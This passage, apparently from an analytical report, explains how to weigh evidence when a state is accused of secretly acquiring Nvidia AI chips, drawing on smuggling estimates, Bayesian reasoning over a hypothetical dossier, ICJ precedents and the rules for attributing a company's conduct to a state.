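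Singapore and Nvidia both had reasons to play down the country's role, so their agreement is not conclusive. Singapore's customs service can check only the goods that arrived there, and in its opening answer to parliament the ministry said only that it "understood" the rest had not passed through Singapore. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was about $35 billion, so 1 per cent would still be about $350 million, enough for more than 1,200 servers at Lui's price. If the figure counts only Nvidia's direct sales, it also leaves out servers that Dell or Super Micro sold to companies in Singapore, including those in the Singapore fraud case.

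During the same parliamentary exchange, an opposition member, Jamus Lim, said that Nvidia had booked $91 billion in nine months, including about $7 billion in Singapore, and that Singapore's share was around 20 per cent. But $7 billion is 8 per cent of $91 billion. Most likely, the $7 billion covered one quarter and the $91 billion covered three. A similar error in a leaked spreadsheet might look like a sign of forgery, but it could also be an ordinary mistake like this one.

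In August 2025 Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) again put Singapore's share of quarterly revenue at 22 per cent, and added that US-based customers accounted for more than 99 per cent of the data-centre computing revenue billed there. Total revenue was $46.7 billion, so customers based elsewhere could still have accounted for as much as $100 million. A US-based customer may also have Chinese owners or resell the chips.

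Nvidia later stopped listing revenue by billing address and began using the location of each customer's headquarters. It also recalculated earlier years, so the same sales now have two different geographies. The table uses billing figures from Voronoi (2025) and headquarters figures from Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the year to January 2025:

| Location | Revenue by billing address | Revenue by customer's headquarters |
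|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Included in "Other" |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

China's total rose by $7.9 billion because it now includes purchases by Chinese-headquartered customers who were billed elsewhere, not because shipments changed. An accuser could present that increase as hidden sales to China. However, it includes gaming and networking products as well as AI chips, and Nvidia warns that goods may go to a different country from the customer's headquarters. Some of those purchases may have been unlawful, but they cannot be identified from either column.

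### Estimates of how many chips reach China

CNAS and Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, have both tried to estimate unrecorded smuggling. CNAS estimated that smugglers sent about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

CNAS modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers and send them on. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buy large numbers directly from server makers or chip makers, and divert some of them. The researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation to get a spread of possible totals. They chose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, and ran the model many times with different values from those ranges.

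The study also found 132 listings for controlled chips from sellers in China on three online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. The researchers called this data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same chips, while the largest buyers may never use a public marketplace.

A newer estimate, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, put the total smuggled through the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate counts only chips physically taken into China, not computing rented elsewhere.

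Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first started from alleged diversions totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and added an allowance for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the amount each one sold, which gave a median of about 700,000.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI's main text assumes that journalists and investigators have found between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted computing power, with a median of 25 per cent, though a footnote gives an upper end of 60 per cent. If chips equivalent to 150,000 H100s in the known cases really reached China, the total would be about 188,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion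 and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from those for chip smuggling.

Two of the alleged cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for nearly 90 per cent of the 282,000. Epoch AI allowed that none of Megaspeed's missing chips might have gone to China. It assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers went there, while prosecutors have specified $510 million or more.

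Comparing the headline numbers from the two studies is a mistake, because 140,000 is a count of chips for one year and 660,000 is a measure of computing power for a longer period. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100 in Epoch AI's unit, and newer chips count as more than one. Counting chips makes the results much closer:

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
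| CNAS | About 136,000 | Not estimated |
| Epoch AI | About 169,000 | About 280,000 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates are not independent. Epoch AI based part of its resale model on the CNAS work, and both groups relied on many of the same news reports. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but also started from the CNAS figure. If the original assumptions about sellers were badly wrong, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

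None of these totals can confirm a particular dossier. A leaked file might allege that a Chinese state laboratory obtained 5,000 chips, about 1 per cent of Epoch AI's central count of 466,000. The count would look the same whether or not the allegation was true. Widespread smuggling nationally makes the allegation more believable at the outset, but it does the same for every accusation of this kind, including invented ones.

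The evidence can also be circular. Epoch AI's list includes allegations from news reports as well as indictments. If a newspaper published a convincing forgery, the alleged chips could enter the next estimate, and an accuser could then cite the larger total to support the forgery. Anyone using an estimate to assess a dossier should first check that the dossier isn't one of the estimate's inputs.

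### Stalled inquiries at the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's files may not show whether US officials had ever found a problem with a company. According to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (December 2026), as quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of the department's inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025.

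According to the report, investigators began passing cases to the FBI out of frustration with interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others. One former official told CBS News that cases "died inside Commerce". These are insiders' accounts, and inquiries can also stall because evidence runs out or staff leave. CNAS had already warned that BIS had too few resources, estimating that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double the bureau's annual export enforcement budget. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

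If BIS has no finding against a company, the company may have done nothing wrong, but the bureau may also have stopped its inquiry before finishing, or the useful evidence may be at the FBI. An investigator should ask both agencies what they examined and when they stopped, then seek the carrier's and importing country's records separately.

The same caution applies when the American files support an accusation. The US government can choose which cases to publicise as well as which to leave unfinished, and because export declarations are confidential, it is hard for outsiders to see what it has left out. If the United States accused China on the basis of a US export filing, a matching import entry from Malaysia would be stronger evidence than a second document from the Commerce Department.

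## Weighing the checks and reaching a finding against a state

An investigator who has questioned the manufacturer, the airline and the customs services will usually have some answers that support the accusation and some that don't. The investigator then has to weigh them together and decide whether the combined evidence is strong enough to accuse a government.

### A dossier alleging 2,000 servers

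In this hypothetical example, an informant sends a newspaper a dossier alleging that a state secretly bought 2,000 servers with eight H200 chips each, or 16,000 chips in all. The dossier contains an invoice, a packing list with serial numbers, a delivery receipt and several air waybills for shipments totalling 352 tonnes.

The weight is the easiest thing to check. Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX H200, its own eight-chip server, gives a maximum weight of 130.45 kilograms, or 170.45 kilograms packed. The shipment should therefore weigh about:

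2,000 × 170.45 kg = 340,900 kg, or 341 tonnes

The waybills add up to 11 tonnes more than that, which pallets could explain. A total of 261 tonnes would probably have meant that the author multiplied the unpacked weight by mistake. Other companies' eight-chip servers weigh different amounts, so the investigator has to use the data sheet for the model on the invoice.

A weight that matches the data sheet means very little, because the data sheet is public and a forger can multiply the unit weight by the number of units. The calculation below therefore leaves the weight out. The weight would matter much more if it came from the airline's own files. A Boeing 777 freighter carries about 100 tonnes, so this order would have filled more than three of them, and an informant cannot add those flights to an airport's records.

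### Three explanations and two checks

The investigator considers three explanations: the servers went to the accused state, somebody fabricated the diversion, or the servers were diverted to someone else. Before checking any serial numbers, the investigator gives these probabilities of 50, 20 and 30 per cent. These figures and all the other inputs to the calculation are invented.

The manufacturer then confirms that the serial numbers are valid and belong to servers of the right model. If the diversion was real, the investigator would expect this 90 per cent of the time, allowing for typing errors and smugglers who alter numbers. If a forger invented the diversion, the chance is lower, say 40 per cent, because they would have needed to copy numbers from real machines.

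To update the probabilities, the investigator multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing this result if that explanation were true. The products are 0.45, 0.08 and 0.27, which add up to 0.80. Dividing each product by 0.80 gives updated probabilities of 56, 10 and 34 per cent.

The valid numbers make it half as likely that the trail was invented, but they are not evidence of who received the servers. The odds that the servers went to the accused state rather than an unknown third party remain 5 to 3, as they were before the check.

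Next, another customer confirms that it bought the same servers and has them installed. The investigator would expect this if a forger had copied the numbers from machines still with their owner, so its chance under invention is 0.6. It is not higher because the owner might have sold the machines or refused to answer. If the servers were in the accused state, the confirmation would have to be false, and the investigator puts the chance of that at 0.02. The chance of the confirmation under a diversion elsewhere is slightly higher, at 0.05, because the customer might be the third party that received them.

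| | Diverted to the accused state | Invented | Diverted to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of valid serial numbers | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the first check | 56% | 10% | 34% |
| Chance that another customer has the servers | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Probability after both checks | 13% | 68% | 19% |

The final row is the product of the three inputs in each column (0.009, 0.048 and 0.0135) divided by the sum of those products, 0.0705. Invention has gone from the least likely explanation to the most likely. But there is still a 32 per cent chance that servers really went missing, so a newspaper would be going too far if it announced it had exposed a forgery.

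The calculation also assumes that a single explanation covers all 2,000 servers. If a forger had added 1,900 copied numbers to a genuine list of 100 diverted servers, none of the three explanations would be right. The investigator should therefore check which numbers the customer confirmed before applying one explanation to the whole order.

#### Changing one input

The result depends heavily on the 0.02 chance that the other customer's confirmation is false. That figure is reasonable if an independent inspector switched on the machines and read the numbers stored inside them. If the customer only sent photographs of stickers, it is far too low, since prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that brokers moved real stickers to dummy servers.

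Raising that single figure to 0.2 changes the final probabilities to 59 per cent for the accused state, 32 per cent for invention and 9 per cent for someone else. The accusation is now more likely to be true than at the start.

A third party could also have used dummies, so its figure should probably rise too. If both figures are 0.2, the result is 47, 25 and 28 per cent, which is so close to the investigator's starting estimates that the photographs would have added almost no information.

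These percentages are still subjective, because someone who distrusts the accused state could start at 80 per cent and reach a different answer from the same checks. But the arithmetic helps people see which input they disagree about, and here they could settle much of the argument by sending someone to switch on the servers.

### Three papers from one source

The dossier's invoice, packing list and delivery receipt all came from the same informant, so they can't be treated as independent evidence. Suppose each of them, taken alone, is three times as likely to turn up if the state is guilty as if it is innocent. Only if they were independent could we multiply 3 by 3 by 3 and move from even odds to 27 to 1, which would make guilt about 96 per cent likely.

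That multiplication is valid only if the papers are independent given guilt or innocence, and these papers are not independent. A forger who has written an invoice will usually write a packing list to go with it. Once investigators have seen the invoice, they can expect the other papers whether or not the informant is honest.

The correct method is to ask how much each new paper adds to the ones already seen. Suppose that after producing the invoice, an honest informant would also have the packing list 90 per cent of the time, and a forger would supply one 75 per cent of the time. The packing list then multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2. If the same goes for the receipt, the total is:

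3 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 4.3 to 1

Starting from even odds, this makes guilt about 81 per cent likely, compared with 75 per cent for the invoice alone. If a forger were as likely as an honest informant to supply all three, the extra papers would leave the odds at 3 to 1.

An air waybill that the investigator gets directly from the airline can add much more than another document from the informant, because the informant did not control it. Likewise, denials from a ministry, an embassy and a state-owned company that all report to the same government should count as little more than one denial.

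The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, applies a rough version of this rule. In its 2005 judgment in Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda, it said it would be cautious about evidence that came from a single source or that a party had prepared specially for the case. It preferred evidence from the time of the events, given by people with direct knowledge of them.

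### The 82 documents in Qatar v. Bahrain

The ICJ has also dealt with a large set of suspect documents from one side. In July 1991 Qatar brought a case against Bahrain over territory that included the Hawar Islands. Qatar filed its main written argument in September 1996, and a year later Bahrain challenged 82 documents attached to it as forgeries.

In March 1998 the court put off deciding who was right and told Qatar to report on the authenticity of each document, while the rest of the case went ahead. The originals had to go to the court's registry, where Bahrain could examine them. Qatar reported that it could not find the originals of six documents and would no longer rely on them.

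Qatar then gave up the other 76, telling the court that experts, including its own, disagreed about whether the documents were physically genuine. According to the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain (Qatar v. Bahrain)*, the judges ordered on 17 February 1999 that the next round of written arguments would not rely on the documents. The court therefore never ruled that anybody had forged them.

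Judge Fortier thought the matter should not end there. In *Separate opinion of Judge Fortier*, he wrote that the documents had been almost the only basis for Qatar's claim to the Hawar Islands, and that they had "polluted" its whole case. When Bahrain challenged them, Qatar kept the claim but changed its argument. Bahrain had appointed Fortier to the bench for this case, as the rules allow, so he was not the most detached observer, but the change of argument is on record.

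A state can submit bad documents in support of a claim that turns out to be right. In March 2001 the International Court of Justice gave the Hawar Islands to Bahrain by twelve votes to five, relying on a British decision from 1939. But the judges unanimously gave Zubarah, a district on the Qatari mainland, to Qatar. Qatar had also used the 82 documents to support its claim to Zubarah, though to a lesser extent.

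An accuser alleging chip diversion could likewise drop the suspect invoice and argue from the remaining evidence. That is fair if the evidence came from a separate source. If investigators looked for it only because of the invoice, they should reconsider how they interpreted it, which the Pentagon's intelligence agency failed to do with the Benin warehouse report.

Withdrawing the documents did not repair Qatar's reputation. Courthouse News reported that Robert Volterra, a lawyer who had represented Bahrain, brought them up again at the ICJ years later while representing the United Arab Emirates against Qatar. That dispute was partly about visas and a blocked website, and the documents were irrelevant to both.

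### Mines with matching serial numbers

The International Court of Justice has also been unpersuaded by serial numbers, even though nobody showed them to be false. *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003) concerns a claim that Iran brought in 1992, after US forces had destroyed three of its offshore oil complexes during the Iran–Iraq war. The United States argued that it acted in self-defence.

Part of that defence concerned the American frigate Samuel B. Roberts, which struck a mine in the Persian Gulf in April 1988. Four days later the United States attacked two of the complexes. Its main evidence against Iran was that other mines found moored in the same area had serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines.

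The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The numbers were good evidence of where the recovered mines came from, but the mine that damaged the ship had exploded, so nobody could check its number. To blame Iran, the judges would have had to infer who laid that mine from the numbers on mines found nearby, and Iraq was also laying mines in the Gulf during the war. The United States had the burden of proof, and the judges held that it had not proved an armed attack by Iran.

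A similar gap could appear in the dossier case. If inspectors found one server from the packing list running in a government laboratory, its serial number would be strong evidence about that server and a good reason to look for the other 1,999, but the laboratory could still have bought a single machine from a reseller.

### How certain a court has to be

The ICJ sets no fixed percentage for proof, but it demands more certainty for graver accusations. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain alleged that two Yugoslav ships had laid mines in Albanian waters with Albania's help. The court found that the evidence fell short of the certainty needed for such an exceptionally grave charge. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the court wrote that evidence for charges of exceptional gravity must be "fully conclusive", and that the same standard applies to attributing the acts to the state.

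The court has been vague about how much evidence less serious charges require. In her separate opinion in the Oil Platforms case, Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that the court had found the American evidence insufficient without saying what would have been enough.

Corfu Channel also allows an accuser to rely more freely on inference when the evidence lies inside the accused state's territory, as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. The court found that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge, because Albania watched that stretch of coast so closely. An accuser might similarly argue that 2,000 servers could not have entered a military base unnoticed, but would first have to prove that the servers were there.

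Secretly buying computer equipment is much less grave than genocide or laying mines in a shipping lane, so the ICJ might not require fully conclusive evidence of a chip purchase alone. The charge would be more serious if the accuser also alleged that the chips were for a prohibited weapon, and it would then need separate evidence of the weapon. The court can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

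Governments rarely need to convince a court before they act. The same dossier may be good enough for one decision and hopeless for another:

| Decision | What the decision-maker needs |
|---|---|
| US agents file a criminal complaint | Probable cause |
| BIS blacklists a foreign company | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it has acted against US security or foreign policy interests |
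| A US jury convicts a smuggler | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| The ICJ upholds an exceptionally grave charge against a state | Fully conclusive evidence |

The 13 per cent from the worked example would meet none of these standards. The 59 per cent from the version with photographs might support a blacklisting, depending on the specific facts behind it, but falls far short of what a jury or the ICJ would need. Someone who cites a blacklisting as proof against a state is treating a finding that met the standard in the second row as if it met the one in the fourth.

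### When a company's purchase is the state's act

Proof that a company received the servers would not establish that its government bought them. The usual rules for attributing a company's conduct to a state come from the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of existing law.

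| Who bought the servers | Is it the state's act? |
|---|---|
| A ministry or an army unit | Yes, even if the official exceeded their authority (Articles 4 and 7) |
| A company that the law has given some public power, such as running prisons | Only if it was using that power when it bought them (Article 5) |
| A company that followed a ministry's instructions to buy them | Yes, whoever owns the company (Article 8) |
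| A state-owned company that bought them for its own cloud business | Normally no |
| A company whose purchase the government later adopted as its own | Yes, if the government did more than approve of it (Article 11) |

Article 8 also covers conduct that a state directs or controls, which the ICJ interprets narrowly. In the Bosnia judgment, it required instructions or effective control for the particular operation in which the violation took place, not just general support for the group. For the 2,000 servers, an investigator would want a ministry's instruction dated before the order, or evidence that a government budget paid for it. A photograph of the company's chairman with a minister would be weak evidence of direction or control.

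The state is responsible only if its act also broke an international obligation, and a breach of American export rules is not automatically a breach of one.

Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes a 2025 ruling in which a US appeals court rejected a claim by companies in China's Pangang Group that they shared the Chinese state's immunity from prosecution. The court held that state ownership and control alone did not give them immunity. Immunity and attribution have different rules, but under both, a company is not treated as the state just because of who owns it. The trial began in July 2026, and prosecutors dropped the case a week later without giving a reason.

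In the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, genuine documents and a proven theft were not enough to establish a link to the Chinese government. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that in January a jury took three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. He had taken confidential documents about AI chip technology to build a startup in China. In August the judge upheld the theft conviction but overturned the espionage verdicts, ruling that the evidence did not prove Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

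### What an exclusion order means

EconoTimes summarised five chip prosecutions involving 14 defendants and listed "one decision excluding key evidence" among the outcomes. It does not name the case or give the judge's reason. A court may exclude evidence for reasons unrelated to whether it is true, but someone defending an accused state could easily present the decision as a finding that American evidence of chip smuggling was false.

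Judges in the United States exclude evidence for several reasons, including an illegal search, improper questioning, or a failure to show that a document is what the prosecution claims. Only the last of these has much to do with forgery, and even then the judge may only have found that the prosecution's proof was too thin. Two other cases show how differently an exclusion can turn out:

- Police questioned Ding in breach of the rule that suspects in custody must hear their rights first. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* barred his statements but allowed the evidence from his devices, because he had given officers the passwords voluntarily. The jury convicted him anyway.
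- Associated Press' *Court rules search of businessman's laptop at border 'unreasonable'* (2015) described the case of Jae Shik Kim, a South Korean businessman whom prosecutors accused of conspiring to sell aircraft technology to Iran. A judge excluded the contents of his laptop because agents had copied and searched all of it with very little suspicion of a current crime. Foster Global reported that prosecutors then dropped the case.

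Neither judge ruled that the excluded evidence was false. Ding may have told the police the truth, and Kim's files may have been what prosecutors said they were. An acquittal or dropped charge after an order excluding evidence therefore doesn't show that no diversion took place.

An exclusion weakens the public record, because the defence never gets to test the evidence before a jury. Anyone who wants to cite the unnamed chip ruling for or against an accusation needs to read the order to find out why the judge excluded the evidence. If the reason was an illegal search, investigators outside that trial could still examine the material. If the reason was authenticity, they should ask the same questions the judge did.

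The ICJ is less strict about how a state got its evidence. In Corfu Channel, Britain swept Albanian waters for mines without permission. The judges held that this had violated Albania's sovereignty, but they still used what the minesweepers had found.

### Protecting sources and testing originals

Accusers often have good reasons not to hand over their documents. A copy may carry a handwritten note, a printer's mark or a file number that only one office's version has, and the accused government could use it to identify an informant. If the document came from an intercepted message, releasing it could reveal that somebody is reading those messages.

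An accused state has good reason to ask for the documents used against it. If it is told only that it "bought 2,000 servers", it can do little more than deny it. With the invoice, it could check whether the official who signed was in office at the time, and with the original, it could test the ink and the stamp. Iran never received copies of some of the papers used against it, whereas Bahrain's experts could examine the originals that Qatar deposited.

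An accuser may also hide a document's weakness by claiming to protect a source, and a guilty state may demand the original to find the informant. A demand for the original is therefore no better as evidence than a refusal to release it.

In a criminal trial, a judge can make the accuser choose between disclosing material and losing the case. This almost happened in a Houston chip-smuggling prosecution, though over policy papers instead of an informant. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reported that in early June the judge, Kenneth Hoyt, ordered prosecutors to give the defence unpublished White House material about the decision to relax restrictions on Nvidia's sales to China. Prosecutors said the material was privileged. Hoyt had indicated that withholding it would justify dismissing the case.

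Hoyt reversed the order on 15 June. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that he decided prosecutors had met their duties without the White House papers. The decision took up one paragraph at the end of an order that also delayed the trial. If he had dismissed the case, the dismissal would not have been evidence either way about whether the defendants smuggled chips.

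The ICJ has much less power over a state that refuses. Under its statute, it can ask for a document and formally note a refusal. In Corfu Channel, Britain withheld naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges declined to hold the refusal against it. A state that makes its accusation at a press conference faces even less pressure.

Partial disclosure can sometimes give each side most of what it needs. The accuser could release the serial numbers and waybill numbers from the dossier but withhold the pages they came from. The manufacturer and the airline could then check the numbers, and the accused could look for the same shipment in its own customs records. This wouldn't work if only a handful of people had ever seen these numbers.

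### Confidential review by a neutral body

Both states could also let a third party examine papers that they won't show each other. For the invented dossier, a small panel might include a document examiner, a customs specialist and an engineer who knows the servers. The accuser would give the panel the originals and explain in confidence how it got them. The accused would supply genuine letters and stamps for comparison, and the panel would put its own questions to the manufacturer, the airline and the other customer. The panel would then publish its conclusion and as much of its reasoning as it safely could.

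The IAEA did part of this job when it compared the Niger letters with genuine ones. The United Nations also has an ombudsperson who reviews people's requests to be removed from its sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. Some governments have agreed to show the ombudsperson confidential material that the person on the list may never see. No organization has a standing role like this in disputes over AI chips.

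The panel could also look for the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how governments could check one another's compliance with a future AI agreement. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could start immediately if governments allowed access, whereas most of the technical methods they describe need years of development.

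One of those methods would check remotely where chips are, partly by measuring how quickly they answer servers around the world. A government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answers. Scher and Thiergart take this risk seriously because they assume that the cheat is a well-funded state. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, though these bring back the problem of protecting sources.

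The panel would learn most about the 2,000 servers by visiting the other customer, which has an interest in showing that its machines are where they should be. The panel could also ask to see the building named on the delivery receipt. Each server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the whole order would need about 20 megawatts before cooling. The servers could not all be running in a building with a one-megawatt supply, but they might be in storage or at another site, so finding such a building would not clear the government.

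Confidential review has serious drawbacks. The accused cannot answer a document it hasn't seen, and may know an innocent explanation that the panel wouldn't think of. A panel that withholds its reasons is asking the public to trust it. Its members could leak the papers or come under pressure from their own governments, and every extra reader puts the source at more risk. The accuser also chooses what to submit, and could leave out the bank's refund or the customer's denial.

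The panel could reduce some of these problems by giving the accused a summary specific enough to answer and by demanding the whole file instead of selected pages, but it would still be slow. Qatar took about a year after Bahrain's challenge to stop relying on its documents, and by then the case was seven years old. A government deciding whether to impose sanctions next week is unlikely to wait that long. If it acted sooner, it would have to say publicly that no one outside the government had yet tested its evidence.

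Finding neutral members would also be difficult. Most countries with the right experts buy American chips, sell to China or host data centres that the November export rule affects. The two states could each reject the other's nominees indefinitely, and the accused might never agree to a review. Refusing would look bad, but even an innocent government might refuse to let foreign engineers count its secret military computers.
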